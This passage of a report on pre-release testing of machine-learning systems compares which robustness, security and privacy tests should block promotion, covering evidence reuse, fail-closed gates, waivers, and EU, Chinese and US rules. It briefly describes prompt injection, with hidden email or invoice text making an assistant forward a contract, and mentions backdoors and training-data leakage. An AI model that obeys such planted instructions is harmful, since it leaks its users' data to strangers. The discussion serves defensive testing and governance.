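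An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot prove one. If the hospital's software reports ε = 2 and the audit shows that ε is at least 2.7, then, barring the audit's 5% risk of error, the code or the proof is wrong. If the audit shows only that ε is at least 0.5, the true value may be 2 or 20. The definition covers every possible dataset, every person and every set of models, while the audit tried one attack on a limited number of records. A stronger attack might have raised the figure, just as a stronger search may find an adversarial example that PGD missed.

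The evidence for the claim therefore has to come from the mathematical proof and a check that the code follows it. The hospital can require both before promotion, preferably with an established software library. It can also block the candidate model if the audit's lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value.

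## Which tests a given system needs, and how they affect one another

Running every test described so far on every candidate would take months per release, and some of the results would be meaningless. The choice of tests depends on how much harm a failure would do, how exposed the system is to that failure, and how well the available test separates bad candidates from good ones. Failing a test should block promotion if the harm is serious, someone or something could plausibly cause it, and the test is reliable. If the test is often wrong, the owner should report its result to the person who approves the release, but the result alone should not determine the decision. If the failure is harmless or nobody can cause it, the owner can omit the test.

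Both a prompt injection and a backdoor could make an email assistant send a contract to a stranger. A tester can measure prompt injection directly, so failing that test should block promotion. Backdoor scanners miss many backdoors and flag many clean models, so their results should be reported but should not block promotion.

### Four systems compared

The table adds two invented systems to the hospital model and the email assistant. An online marketplace uses an image classifier to reject photographs of banned goods, and anyone can upload a picture and see whether it is accepted. An insurer uses a claims model, a language model fine-tuned on its customers' claim files, to draft letters, and an employee reads each one before it goes out. The table is this report's own synthesis and does not come from a standard.

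| Test and measure | Hospital model | Public image classifier | Email assistant | Claims model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic relations: violations beyond the tolerance | Block for unit conversions; report for clinical expectations, which can be wrong | Report: a crop may really remove the banned item | Report: rewording can change a request | Report: rewording can change a request |
| Changed inputs: upper confidence limit on error in the worst group | Block: missed patients come to harm, and dated records exist | Block: sellers' photographs change, and labels are cheap | Block on task success: an assistant that refuses everything would pass the security tests | Report: an employee reads every letter |
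| Adversarial inputs: success rate of an adaptive attack | Report, for rounding by staff: outsiders cannot reach the inputs | Block: anyone can upload and try again | Omit: the injection test covers this | Omit: the injection test covers this |
| Robustness certificate: share of inputs certified at a stated limit | Report, if the model is a small neural network | Report: sellers' tricks exceed the limits | Omit: the model is too large | Omit: the model is too large |
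| Model copying: share of attacks built on a copy that fool the original | Omit: only staff can query it | Report: the adversarial test already assumes full knowledge | Omit: anyone can buy the same model | Omit: only staff can query it |
| Records of origin: missing sources or signatures, hashes that differ | Block: cheap and exact | Block: cheap and exact | Block: cheap and exact | Block: cheap and exact |
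| Backdoor scan: alarms | Omit: most scanners are for other kinds of model | Report, if the network came from outside | Report, if the supplier shares the weights | Report: many alarms are false |
| Prompt injection: success after *k* adaptive attempts | Omit: it reads only measurements | Omit: it returns only a label | Block: any stranger can send an email | Report: it has no tools, and an employee reads every letter |
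| Permissions: any wrong result | Block: only a patient's own staff may see the score | Block: a rejected listing must stay offline | Block: a sent message cannot be recalled | Block: only claims staff may use it |
| Membership inference: true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | Report: it reveals little beyond a hospital stay | Omit: the photographs were already public | Omit: the company lacks the training data | Report: the attacker must already have the file |
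| Memorised text: chance of extraction within a realistic number of attempts | Omit: it returns only a score | Omit: it returns only a label | Omit, unless the company fine-tunes the model | Block: a letter could repeat another customer's details |
| Differential privacy: proof, code check and cumulative epsilon | Block if the hospital claims a guarantee | Omit | Omit | Block if the insurer claims a guarantee |

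Some entries depend on how people use the system. If the insurer starts sending letters without an employee's approval, the claims model's tests for changed inputs and prompt injection should block promotion. If the hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, the membership inference test should block promotion too. The owner should therefore record the reason for each omission and review it whenever the use changes.

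A mandatory privacy test will sometimes block a hospital model that would have found more deteriorating patients, so the use of health data doesn't by itself justify making every privacy test mandatory. For a model trained on all inpatients, it is better to have a person weigh the membership inference result against that benefit than to apply a fixed threshold.

### When fixing one problem worsens another

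If the marketplace's classifier fails the adversarial test, retraining it on adversarial examples can make it leak more about its training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Song and colleagues, was an early study of this problem. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Song and colleagues found that robust models are often vulnerable to membership inference, and Hayes examined in 2020 how the effect depends on the size of the alterations and of the training set. A likely reason for the extra leakage is that adversarial training fits the model to many altered copies of each record, which gives each record more influence.

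Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, measured the leak with LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack described earlier. They compared two forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, one based on PGD and one called TRADES. They also tried a penalty, DeMem, meant to stop the model from memorising unusual images:

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
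|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.3% | 36.0% | 20.3% |
| PGD with DeMem | 80.1% | 35.0% | 12.4% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 44.4% | 12.1% |
| TRADES with DeMem | 80.8% | 42.9% | 8.5% |
| PGD with private training | 38.6% | 23.9% | Not reported |

Luo and Li report no leakage figure for an ordinarily trained model on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues identified 8.4% of members with the same attack on such a model, but their networks and settings differed from Luo and Li's, so the comparison is rough.

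More robust models did not always leak more. TRADES was more robust than PGD training and leaked less, both here and on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset with 100 classes. A team whose model fails the privacy test after adversarial training should therefore try another form of it before giving up robustness. DeMem is a less dependable remedy. With PGD training on CIFAR-100, it lowered the share of members found by the attack only from 67.2% to 64.7%.

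The last row of the table shows how badly adversarial and private training can combine. The result is worse than it looks because Luo and Li added far too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 times the clipping length, which is the most that one record can add to a training step, so one record could shift the total by 20 standard deviations. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the clipping or other training settings, but stronger noise would probably lower accuracy further.

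Private training can weaken robustness, but it does not always do so. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites one study in which it made models easier to attack and another in which private models were robust. The owner has to measure the effect on their own model.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found a related conflict in face recognition models. Their attacker has the model's weights and tries to generate a recognisable picture of a person in the training data. A separate classifier judges whether the picture shows the right person. Against one defence, NegLS, the standard attack succeeded 10.5% of the time. After the researchers changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, it succeeded 69.2% of the time.

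A formula based on accuracy and robustness predicted leakage across 13 kinds of model much better with these stronger attacks and a judge that was itself adversarially trained. The more robust models tended to leak more. For one adversarially trained model, the standard judge recognised 43.0% of the pictures, while the adversarially trained judge recognised 90.1% of them. If the marketplace trained a classifier on its sellers' faces, it could no longer omit the privacy tests.

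### Private training and small groups

Private training can make a model less accurate for small groups of people because the noise is the same size for every group. Suppose a training batch contains 500 patients with a common condition and five with a rare one. If each patient's correction is clipped to a maximum length *C*, the 500 can move the total correction by up to 500*C* and the five by only 5*C*. Noise with a standard deviation of 2*C* is 0.4% of the larger signal and 40% of the smaller. Clipping may make this worse, since a model often makes large errors on rare cases and clipping shortens the large corrections these errors produce. The overall error may hardly change, because the group is small.

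Evidence is mixed on which examples account for the lost accuracy. When Luo and Li applied private training to CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 54.1%, and much of the loss came from typical images. They did not study groups of people, so their result does not show that patients with rare diseases avoid such a loss.

The problem can also arise when several hospitals train a model together by exchanging updates instead of records. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that differential privacy can make the model less useful when each participant has little data. Differences between hospitals also make poisoning harder to detect, because many defences discard updates that look unlike the rest, and honest updates from a children's hospital may look unusual too.

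Because of these interactions, all the tests must run on the same final candidate. If a team tests a model for robustness, retrains it to pass the privacy test and promotes the retrained version, the robustness result is for a model the team isn't releasing. The team should also promote the candidate exactly as tested, without further training or compression.

### Which changes require new tests

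After promotion, the owner will want to change parts of the system without repeating every test. An old result remains valid only if nothing that could affect it has changed. Alenezi's six parts of a version, listed in the first section, are a useful place to start checking, because a change to any of them can change the system's behaviour.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that can usually carry over |
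|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt injection, task success | Permission tests; privacy tests run directly on the weights |
| Tool or permission | Permission tests, prompt injection, task success | Privacy tests run directly on the weights |
| Training data | Checks of the data and its origin, then everything listed under "Weights" after retraining | Permission tests |
| Test data | Every test that uses it, on both the candidate and the current model | Tests that do not use it |
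| Base model | Records of origin, then everything listed under "Weights" | Permission tests |
| Weights, including any fine-tuning or compression | Every test that runs the model, and any privacy proof if training used personal data again | Permission tests; origin checks on unchanged data |
| Software or settings that run the model | Agreement with the tested version; every test of the model if answers differ | Checks of the training data |

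If a language model judges a test's results, a new version of that model should also trigger a rerun of the test. Nirujan and colleagues describe research in which such judges changed their verdicts when the same material was presented in a different order.

Owners can automate these decisions by listing each test's inputs and repeating the test when one changes. This saves a lot of work, but if the list is incomplete, a test may not be repeated when it should be. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) examined 38,083 changes to 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that repeats a step only when one of its listed inputs has changed. Under DVC's rule, 83.4% of the steps did not have to run again. But in 3.3% of the changes, the rule reused at least one result even though code or settings used to produce it had changed.

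Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of these cases by hand. They confirmed a missing input in 36 and judged that the change had plausibly altered the result in 14. This implies that about 1.2% of all changes left a misleading result in place. Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence for a gate, had the highest share of reused results that were out of date, at 4.9%.

The office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, corrected a line in its evaluation script in January 2024. The old line capped estimated values at 1 instead of keeping them from falling below 1. The project had not listed the script as an input, so DVC would have reused the old evaluation instead of running it again. The office added its scripts to its lists of inputs that August, and the researchers found no case of outdated results being reused in the next 141 changes.

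Software can find most missing inputs by tracing which files each program imports. When these files were added to the input lists in the 714 projects, the share of changes that caused outdated results to be reused fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, and 81.6% of steps still did not need to be rerun. Random spot checks, which repeated 10% of the reused steps and added any missing inputs found, reduced the reuse of outdated results by at most 22%. A discrepancy found in a spot check is therefore a reason to rebuild the whole list.

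### A pipeline that blocks when evidence is missing

A fail-closed pipeline treats missing evidence like a failed test. In their review of 44 studies, Nirujan and colleagues describe such a design by Butt and colleagues. The pipeline turns the owner's rules into code and applies them during data preparation, training, validation, release and operation. A model advances only if the evidence satisfies the rules, and the pipeline keeps signed copies of the evidence. Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) show that one bundle of evidence can be used in assessments under several sets of rules.

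For the hospital model, the gate would take the list of mandatory tests from the hospital's policy. It would accept a result only if

1. the result is a pass;
2. an authorised tester signed it;
3. it followed the current rules for that test;
4. it applies to the intended use, such as adult wards;
5. the hashes of the model, data and other listed inputs match the candidate's;
6. it has not expired.

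These conditions follow Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, who tested three gates against nine kinds of faulty or dishonest evidence. In one case, somebody changed a failed privacy result to a pass. In another, the model's own developers signed its robustness result. The first gate released a model whenever all the scheduled tests passed. It stopped only one of the nine, because nobody had checked that the schedule was complete. The second required a signed pass for every mandatory test, but did not check who had signed it or which version it described. It stopped three. The third gate applied all the conditions and stopped eight. The ninth case was a missing input, which no gate can detect from an incomplete list.

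Nirujan and colleagues describe a pipeline design that requires human approval and additional checks for high-risk models and fewer checks for others. The development team should not set its own model's risk level, since a lower level would mean fewer tests.

Many teams would fail this kind of gate at first because they keep too few records. In one study that Nirujan and colleagues review, 85 open-source projects used libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, but rarely logged privacy settings or results for separate groups. An owner could run the gate for a few releases without blocking any, to find the missing records, and then announce a date when it becomes binding.

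### Waivers

Sometimes waiting for a test is more dangerous than releasing without it. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the email assistant, and the supplier's repaired model is ready but the full injection test takes a week. The company could release the repaired model with a waiver, which is a recorded decision to promote a candidate despite a missing or failed mandatory test. Without an official waiver procedure, people under pressure may switch off the gate, and nobody will know which tests they skipped.

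The waiver should name the version, the test, the known risk, the reason for the hurry and the person who accepts the risk. That person should not be the developer who wants the release. The waiver should also state what will limit the harm in the meantime and when the waiver expires. Here, the company might let the assistant draft messages but not send them for seven days. If the assistant has not passed the test by then, it should stay in this restricted mode or go offline. The waiver should not carry over to another version.

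Permission tests should almost never need a waiver, because they take minutes. If the company keeps waiving the same test, it should make the test faster or admit that it isn't mandatory. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) recommends logging every refusal and every case passed to a person, along with the rule and evidence involved. The same log can hold the waivers.

### Limited release and rollback

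A limited release tests what the earlier tests could not reproduce, such as how nurses respond to the alarms. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* gives the example of a rule that stops the release if the error rate rises more than 2% above the old version's. The owner has to state whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. A rise from 5% to 5.2% is a relative increase of 4% but only 0.2 percentage points.

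Small trials also give noisy results. With 200 cases and a true error rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a rise of two points could easily be chance, and a real rise could easily go unnoticed.

Error rates are also a poor measure of security or privacy. A claims model can write excellent letters to 200 customers and still be able to repeat another customer's file. A limited release therefore cannot replace the tests a model must pass before promotion.

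Before release, the owner should choose a version to restore if the release goes wrong and check that this version is still safe. Last month's email assistant may be vulnerable to an attack discovered last week, or may not work with a tool the company has since changed. The company should run new attacks on the fallback version as well as the candidate. Alenezi also suggests simple rules or a simpler model as a fallback. The hospital could return to a scoring chart that nurses fill in by hand, if they still practise using it.

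### Whether the testing tools are maintained

Owners also depend on testing software that other people maintain, often without pay. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 such tools on GitHub. On January 21, 2026, only five had received a change to their main code in the previous 180 days, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it. The paper gives two estimates of the median time before a project becomes inactive, 2.9 and 3.4 years.

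Popular tools were not reliably maintained. CleverHans, the most watched of the 28 tools, was inactive, and so was AutoAttack, the standard minimum test for image classifiers. An inactive tool can still work well, since a finished attack may need few changes, but it may stop working with newer software or lack newer attacks. The tools also cover a narrow range of attacks and models. Of the supported attacks, 89.1% alter inputs to a finished model, and only three tools are aimed at large language models.

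A broken attack tool can make a model look safe, because an attack that never runs properly never succeeds, and the gate records a success rate of zero. Before each test, the owner should run the tool on a model with a known weakness. For example, an undefended image classifier should lose nearly all its accuracy under AutoAttack, and if it doesn't, the gate should treat the test as missing. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend recording the tool's exact version, settings and supporting software. The owner can then repeat the test later, even if the project has disappeared.

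## What laws and standards require

An organisation can make any of these tests mandatory by its own policy, but outside rules with varying legal force may also apply. Laws are binding. Harmonised standards are optional, but following one gives the owner a presumption of conformity: authorities assume the system meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. Other voluntary standards, such as the ISO/IEC specification on AI testing described earlier, have no legal effect unless a law or contract refers to them.

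The main binding text is the EU's AI Act of 2024. The table compares its testing requirements with four other texts: ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a voluntary European standard; Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators; and one text each from China and the United States.

| Text and force | What to test | Who tests | When | Pass mark |
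|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15: binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Consistent performance, accuracy, robustness, security | The provider | During development as appropriate, and always before sale or first use | The provider sets it in advance |
| AI Act, Article 55: already binding on the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks, partly through adversarial testing | The model's provider | No fixed point | None |
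| ETSI EN 304 223: voluntary | Security | The developer, then the organisation that deploys the system | Before release and before deployment | None |
| Opinion 28/2024: regulators' reading of binding law | Whether anyone could obtain personal data from the model | Whoever claims that the model is anonymous | Before relying on that claim | The likelihood must be "insignificant" |
| China's TC260-003: technical document for public generative AI services | Training data and answers | The provider or an outside assessor | Before registering the service | Fixed percentages |
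| US guidance on planned changes to medical devices: voluntary route | Each planned update | The manufacturer | Before releasing the update | The manufacturer proposes it and the regulator reviews it |

### The AI Act's tests for high-risk systems

Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that are already subject to safety laws, such as medical devices, if those laws require an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which can be an organisation that builds a system for its own use.

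The hospital model would belong to the first group if medical-device law required an outside body to assess it. The email assistant, the marketplace's image classifier and the insurer's letter-writing model would probably belong to neither group, although the insurer's model would be high-risk if it helped price health insurance. These two articles may therefore not require the email assistant to be tested, even though it can send contracts to strangers.

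Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before selling it or putting it into service (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other technical requirements. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

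"Prior defined" rules out choosing a threshold after seeing the results. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the word fits a limit on the failure rate better than a promise that the system will never fail. The Act also sets no threshold value, sample size or confidence level. Suppose the hospital decides in advance that the measured error rate must be below 5% on 100 patients. Four errors would meet that threshold, although the true error rate could be as high as about 9%. A regulator could still object, because Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. The hospital would have a better defence if it had required the upper confidence limit to be below 5%.

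artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* covers what the system must achieve. It needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy and how it measured it in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require the same for robustness.

The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within itself or its environment. This wording plausibly covers distribution shift, though the article does not mention it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links robustness when there is no attacker to such shifts. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the provider must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

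For security, Article 15 lists five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to take measures, "where appropriate", against the attacks it lists, so a hospital could justify doing little about an attack that nobody could carry out. The article does not prescribe a test for each attack. The duty to test the measures comes from Article 9, which requires testing to ensure compliance with Article 15. Membership inference appears only in a recital, the explanatory part of the law (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Prompt injection is not listed by name, although an email with hidden instructions arguably fits the listed category of inputs designed to make a model err.

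### When the duties begin

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Sources give different adoption dates for the regulation because Parliament took its position on June 16, 2026, the Council decided on June 29 (Council of the European Union, 2026), and the two presidents signed it on July 8, which is its official date. It took effect on July 27.

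A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the hospital is a public authority, it must comply by August 2, 2030 even if it changes nothing. The European Union's amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Retraining the same network on newer records might not count, while replacing it with another type of model and adding new inputs probably would. The hospital should decide which changes it considers significant before the relevant date, and record why.

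Article 43 of the Act requires a system that has passed its assessment to undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A provider that expects to retrain a system should therefore describe the retraining and its limits in the documents for the first assessment.

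The amendment could also replace some of the tests. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where product-specific law already gives at least equal protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply. The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but its provider must still show that it is accurate and robust.

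### Who checks the provider's tests

For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only Annex III systems on the European Union's new list for outside assessors. For regulated products, the assessment follows the product's own law and must include the AI Act's requirements. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards, it can do so only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements.

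A provider who builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model may be unable to test it alone. The Act requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help that company, including with access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out that change. The amendment made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine.

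### General-purpose models

The email assistant's supplier may have its own duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market, for example to public health or security. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), they became enforceable a year later.

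The article sets no pass mark and does not specify how many attacks to try. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice or by showing the Commission another adequate method. The provider's tests also have a different purpose from the company's. A provider might show that its model gives little help to someone planning an attack on a power grid without testing whether text in an invoice can make an email assistant forward a contract.

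### One harmonised standard so far

A European standard needs more than publication by a standards body to become harmonised. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) develop it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15 then extends only to the requirements the standard covers, according to the Commission's draft request for AI standards.

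By October 2026, one standard had completed this process. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, by CEN-CENELEC (2026), announced the publication of EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, including written procedures for testing. Following the standard gives no presumption that a model is robust or secure. For example, a hospital could follow every procedure in its quality manual and still set too lenient an error threshold.

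The cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 was still a draft in June 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes it as covering the attacks in Article 15 and giving "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence achieves its goal. Until such standards are harmonised, providers have to justify their own choice of attacks and thresholds.

On November 27, 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The standards matter because the Act doesn't specify most of the numbers, so the people who write them may in practice decide how much testing is enough.

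### ETSI's security standard

EN 304 223, which ETSI published in December 2025, already covers AI security but gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

| Provision | Verb |
|---|---|
| Developers test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| Organisations that deploy a system test it first, with the developer's support | Shall |
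| Both re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall |
| Both use independent security testers with relevant skills | Should |
| Developers check whether outputs let users reconstruct training data or non-public parts of the model | Should |
| Developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests | Should |
| Threat models cover poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, which infers sensitive training data from outputs | Should |

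An organisation could therefore follow every requirement without hiring an outside tester or checking for memorised data. The required tests could also be weak, because ETSI specifies no attacks, number of attempts or acceptable success rate. A short run of old attacks might count as a security test, even though the standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as a risk. An owner who adopts the standard has to add the missing test details, and can change any "should" to "shall" in their own policy.

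Under the rule on released models, when the supplier offers its next model, the company with the email assistant has to evaluate that model itself instead of relying on the system card. The rule on updates is only a recommendation, and the standard does not define "major". Rewording one line of the standing instructions might not qualify, and the standard recommends only that developers log such changes.

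Other requirements match checks described earlier. Developers must document where public training data came from and publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice, assess the risk and add safeguards. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

### When a model counts as anonymous

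The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to many systems that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk. Article 32 requires a level of security that suits the risk, including regular tests of the measures that protect personal data where appropriate. This requirement can apply to the email assistant because employees' mail contains personal data.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The Board adopted the opinion in December 2024 after a request from the Irish regulator. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that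 the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

The Board expects regulators to examine how the owner selected and prepared the data, trained the model and limited its outputs. They should also examine the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the owner's tests. The attacks the Board names include membership inference, attribute inference (working out an unknown fact about a person), reproduction of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. Differential privacy can support the claim. Access also matters, because a model that only hospital staff can query faces different attackers from one that anyone can download.

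The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". A membership attack that finds 1% of patients at a false positive rate of 0.1% is evidence of a leak, but it is unclear whether that rules out anonymity. A failed attack does not prove anonymity either. If the documents do not show that the owner took effective measures, a regulator may still find that the owner has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

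A model that is not anonymous can still be lawful to use, but its owner has to comply with the GDPR for the model itself, for example by having a legal basis for using it and respecting people's rights over their data. It is safer for the hospital to start by treating the model as covered by the GDPR than to claim it is anonymous, because a later attack might disprove that claim.

### Examples from China and the United States

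China's TC260-003, a technical document on the security of public generative AI services from February 2024, sets numerical thresholds, which the European texts lack. Assessors must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. They must also sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

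These thresholds apply to the measured score, without a margin for chance. A service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would reach 90% on 1,000 independent questions about one time in six. The tests mainly cover unlawful or harmful content, including political content, so a high score is not evidence that the service resists prompt injection or protects its training data.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer ask for approval of future model updates when it first submits a device. Under the agency's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer submits a plan describing each intended change, the data and methods for testing it, the criteria it must meet and the risks it could create. Submitting a plan is optional, but the manufacturer must follow it once the agency authorises it.

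If the hospital model were a commercial product in the United States, its maker could propose retraining it every year on new patients, with a limit on the error in each age group. The FDA would review that limit before the first retraining, and a retrained version could go to hospitals without a new submission only if it met the limit. Under the AI Act, a provider who assesses its own system can choose a threshold without such a review.

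## Whether these tests should be a condition of release

The email assistant and many systems like it fall outside the strictest of these laws, so their owners decide whether a missing or failed test should stop a release. The case for making robustness, security and privacy tests mandatory rests on five premises:

1. Failures of these kinds cause serious harm.
2. Ordinary accuracy tests miss them.
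3. The special tests detect enough of them.
4. Teams that are free to skip the tests often do.
5. Blocking a release costs less than the harm it prevents.

All five have to hold for the particular test and system. A sound argument for requiring permission tests on an email assistant may not justify requiring a backdoor scan of the same assistant.

### Serious harm that accuracy tests miss

The harm from a failure ranges from almost none, when an application puts a holiday photograph in the wrong album, to something more serious, when an assistant sends a contract to a stranger and may lose its owner a customer. If the assistant leaks the company's own contracts, the company bears most of the loss and so has its own reason to test. But when the insurer's claims model reveals a customer's medical history, the loss falls on the customer, and the insurer may never hear of it. The case for a rule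 from outside the organisation is therefore strongest where a failure hurts people who had no say in the release.

The claim that accuracy tests miss these failures has the best support of the five. An ordinarily trained image classifier can score 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The language models that Hu and colleagues poisoned did as well on general benchmarks as an unpoisoned one. Ordinary changes in the inputs are a partial exception, because accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on new data when the models compared differ greatly in quality.

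### Whether gates work

A test can find faults in a laboratory without making production any safer, so the case for requiring it before release needs evidence of both. The laboratory evidence is good for some tests, such as permission tests, and poor for others, such as backdoor scans. There is little evidence for any of them that requiring the test reduces failures in production.

The review by Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings or over long periods of use. One weakness of the review is that the two people who screened the full papers often disagreed about which to include (their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They settled the conflicts by discussion. Alenezi also considers the benefit of such practices largely unmeasured, and suggests comparing organisations before and after they adopt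 them, with similar organisations as controls, and measuring outcomes such as the share of releases that cause a failure.

That study would be hard to do well. Organisations that adopt gates early are probably more careful in other ways, which would make the gates look more effective than they are. A blocked model also causes no incidents, so nobody sees what the gate prevented. An owner could recover some of this information by running blocked candidates in shadow. A hospital could then learn whether a model that failed its test for older patients really does miss more of them. Shadow running would reveal little about a model blocked for leaking its training data, because the leak happens only when somebody goes looking for it.

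The lack of production evidence makes it hard to justify one fixed set of pass marks for every organisation, but it does not show that gates fail.

### What teams do when nobody requires the tests

The oldest figures come from Google, where Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams for *The ML Test Score*. None of the 28 tests on their list was in use at more than 80% of the teams, though most had earned at least partial credit at half the teams or more. Teams considered the tests worth doing, but many skipped them, even in a company that Breck and colleagues describe as valuing rigorous testing. The survey dates from 2017 and covers one company, and none of the tests attacks the model, so it is evidence that teams neglect useful tests in general.

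In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) read the test code of 11 open-source projects and sorted each test case by the property it checked. Security and privacy accounted for 2% in computer vision projects, 0.9% in application platforms and 0.5% in language projects, although another passage gives 2% for application platforms and 1% for language projects.

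These percentages count test cases, not teams, so 2% means one test case in 50. A project with 5,000 small checks of data formats and one thorough set of attacks would score close to zero. Counting projects is more informative, and only five of the 11 had any security or privacy tests. Most of those tests would suit any conventional program. The project with the largest share, a document archive called paperless-ng, checked encryption, user sessions, access control and the handling of spam.

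Openja and colleagues counted tests for poisoned data and altered inputs separately, and found the first kind in at least 90% of the projects. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the examples include errors introduced into training data, invalid inputs and random noise. A model can withstand all of these and still fail when somebody chooses the changes deliberately. The researchers also could not count tests that a company runs privately before a release, because those leave no trace in public code.

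Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. The answers did not support the hypothesis that company policies follow good security practice against attacks on models. Respondents with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. The sample is too small to represent an industry, and some respondents were recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. The survey also did not ask how often anyone runs the tests.

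Kakkad and colleagues also describe two larger, older studies. Interviews at 28 organisations found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems, and a study of 72 practitioners found little awareness of the threats. In a separate part of their own work, nine of 15 students had learned about attacks on websites through hacking contests, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way. If teams skip the tests because nobody knows how to run them, requiring the tests will achieve little until more people know how.

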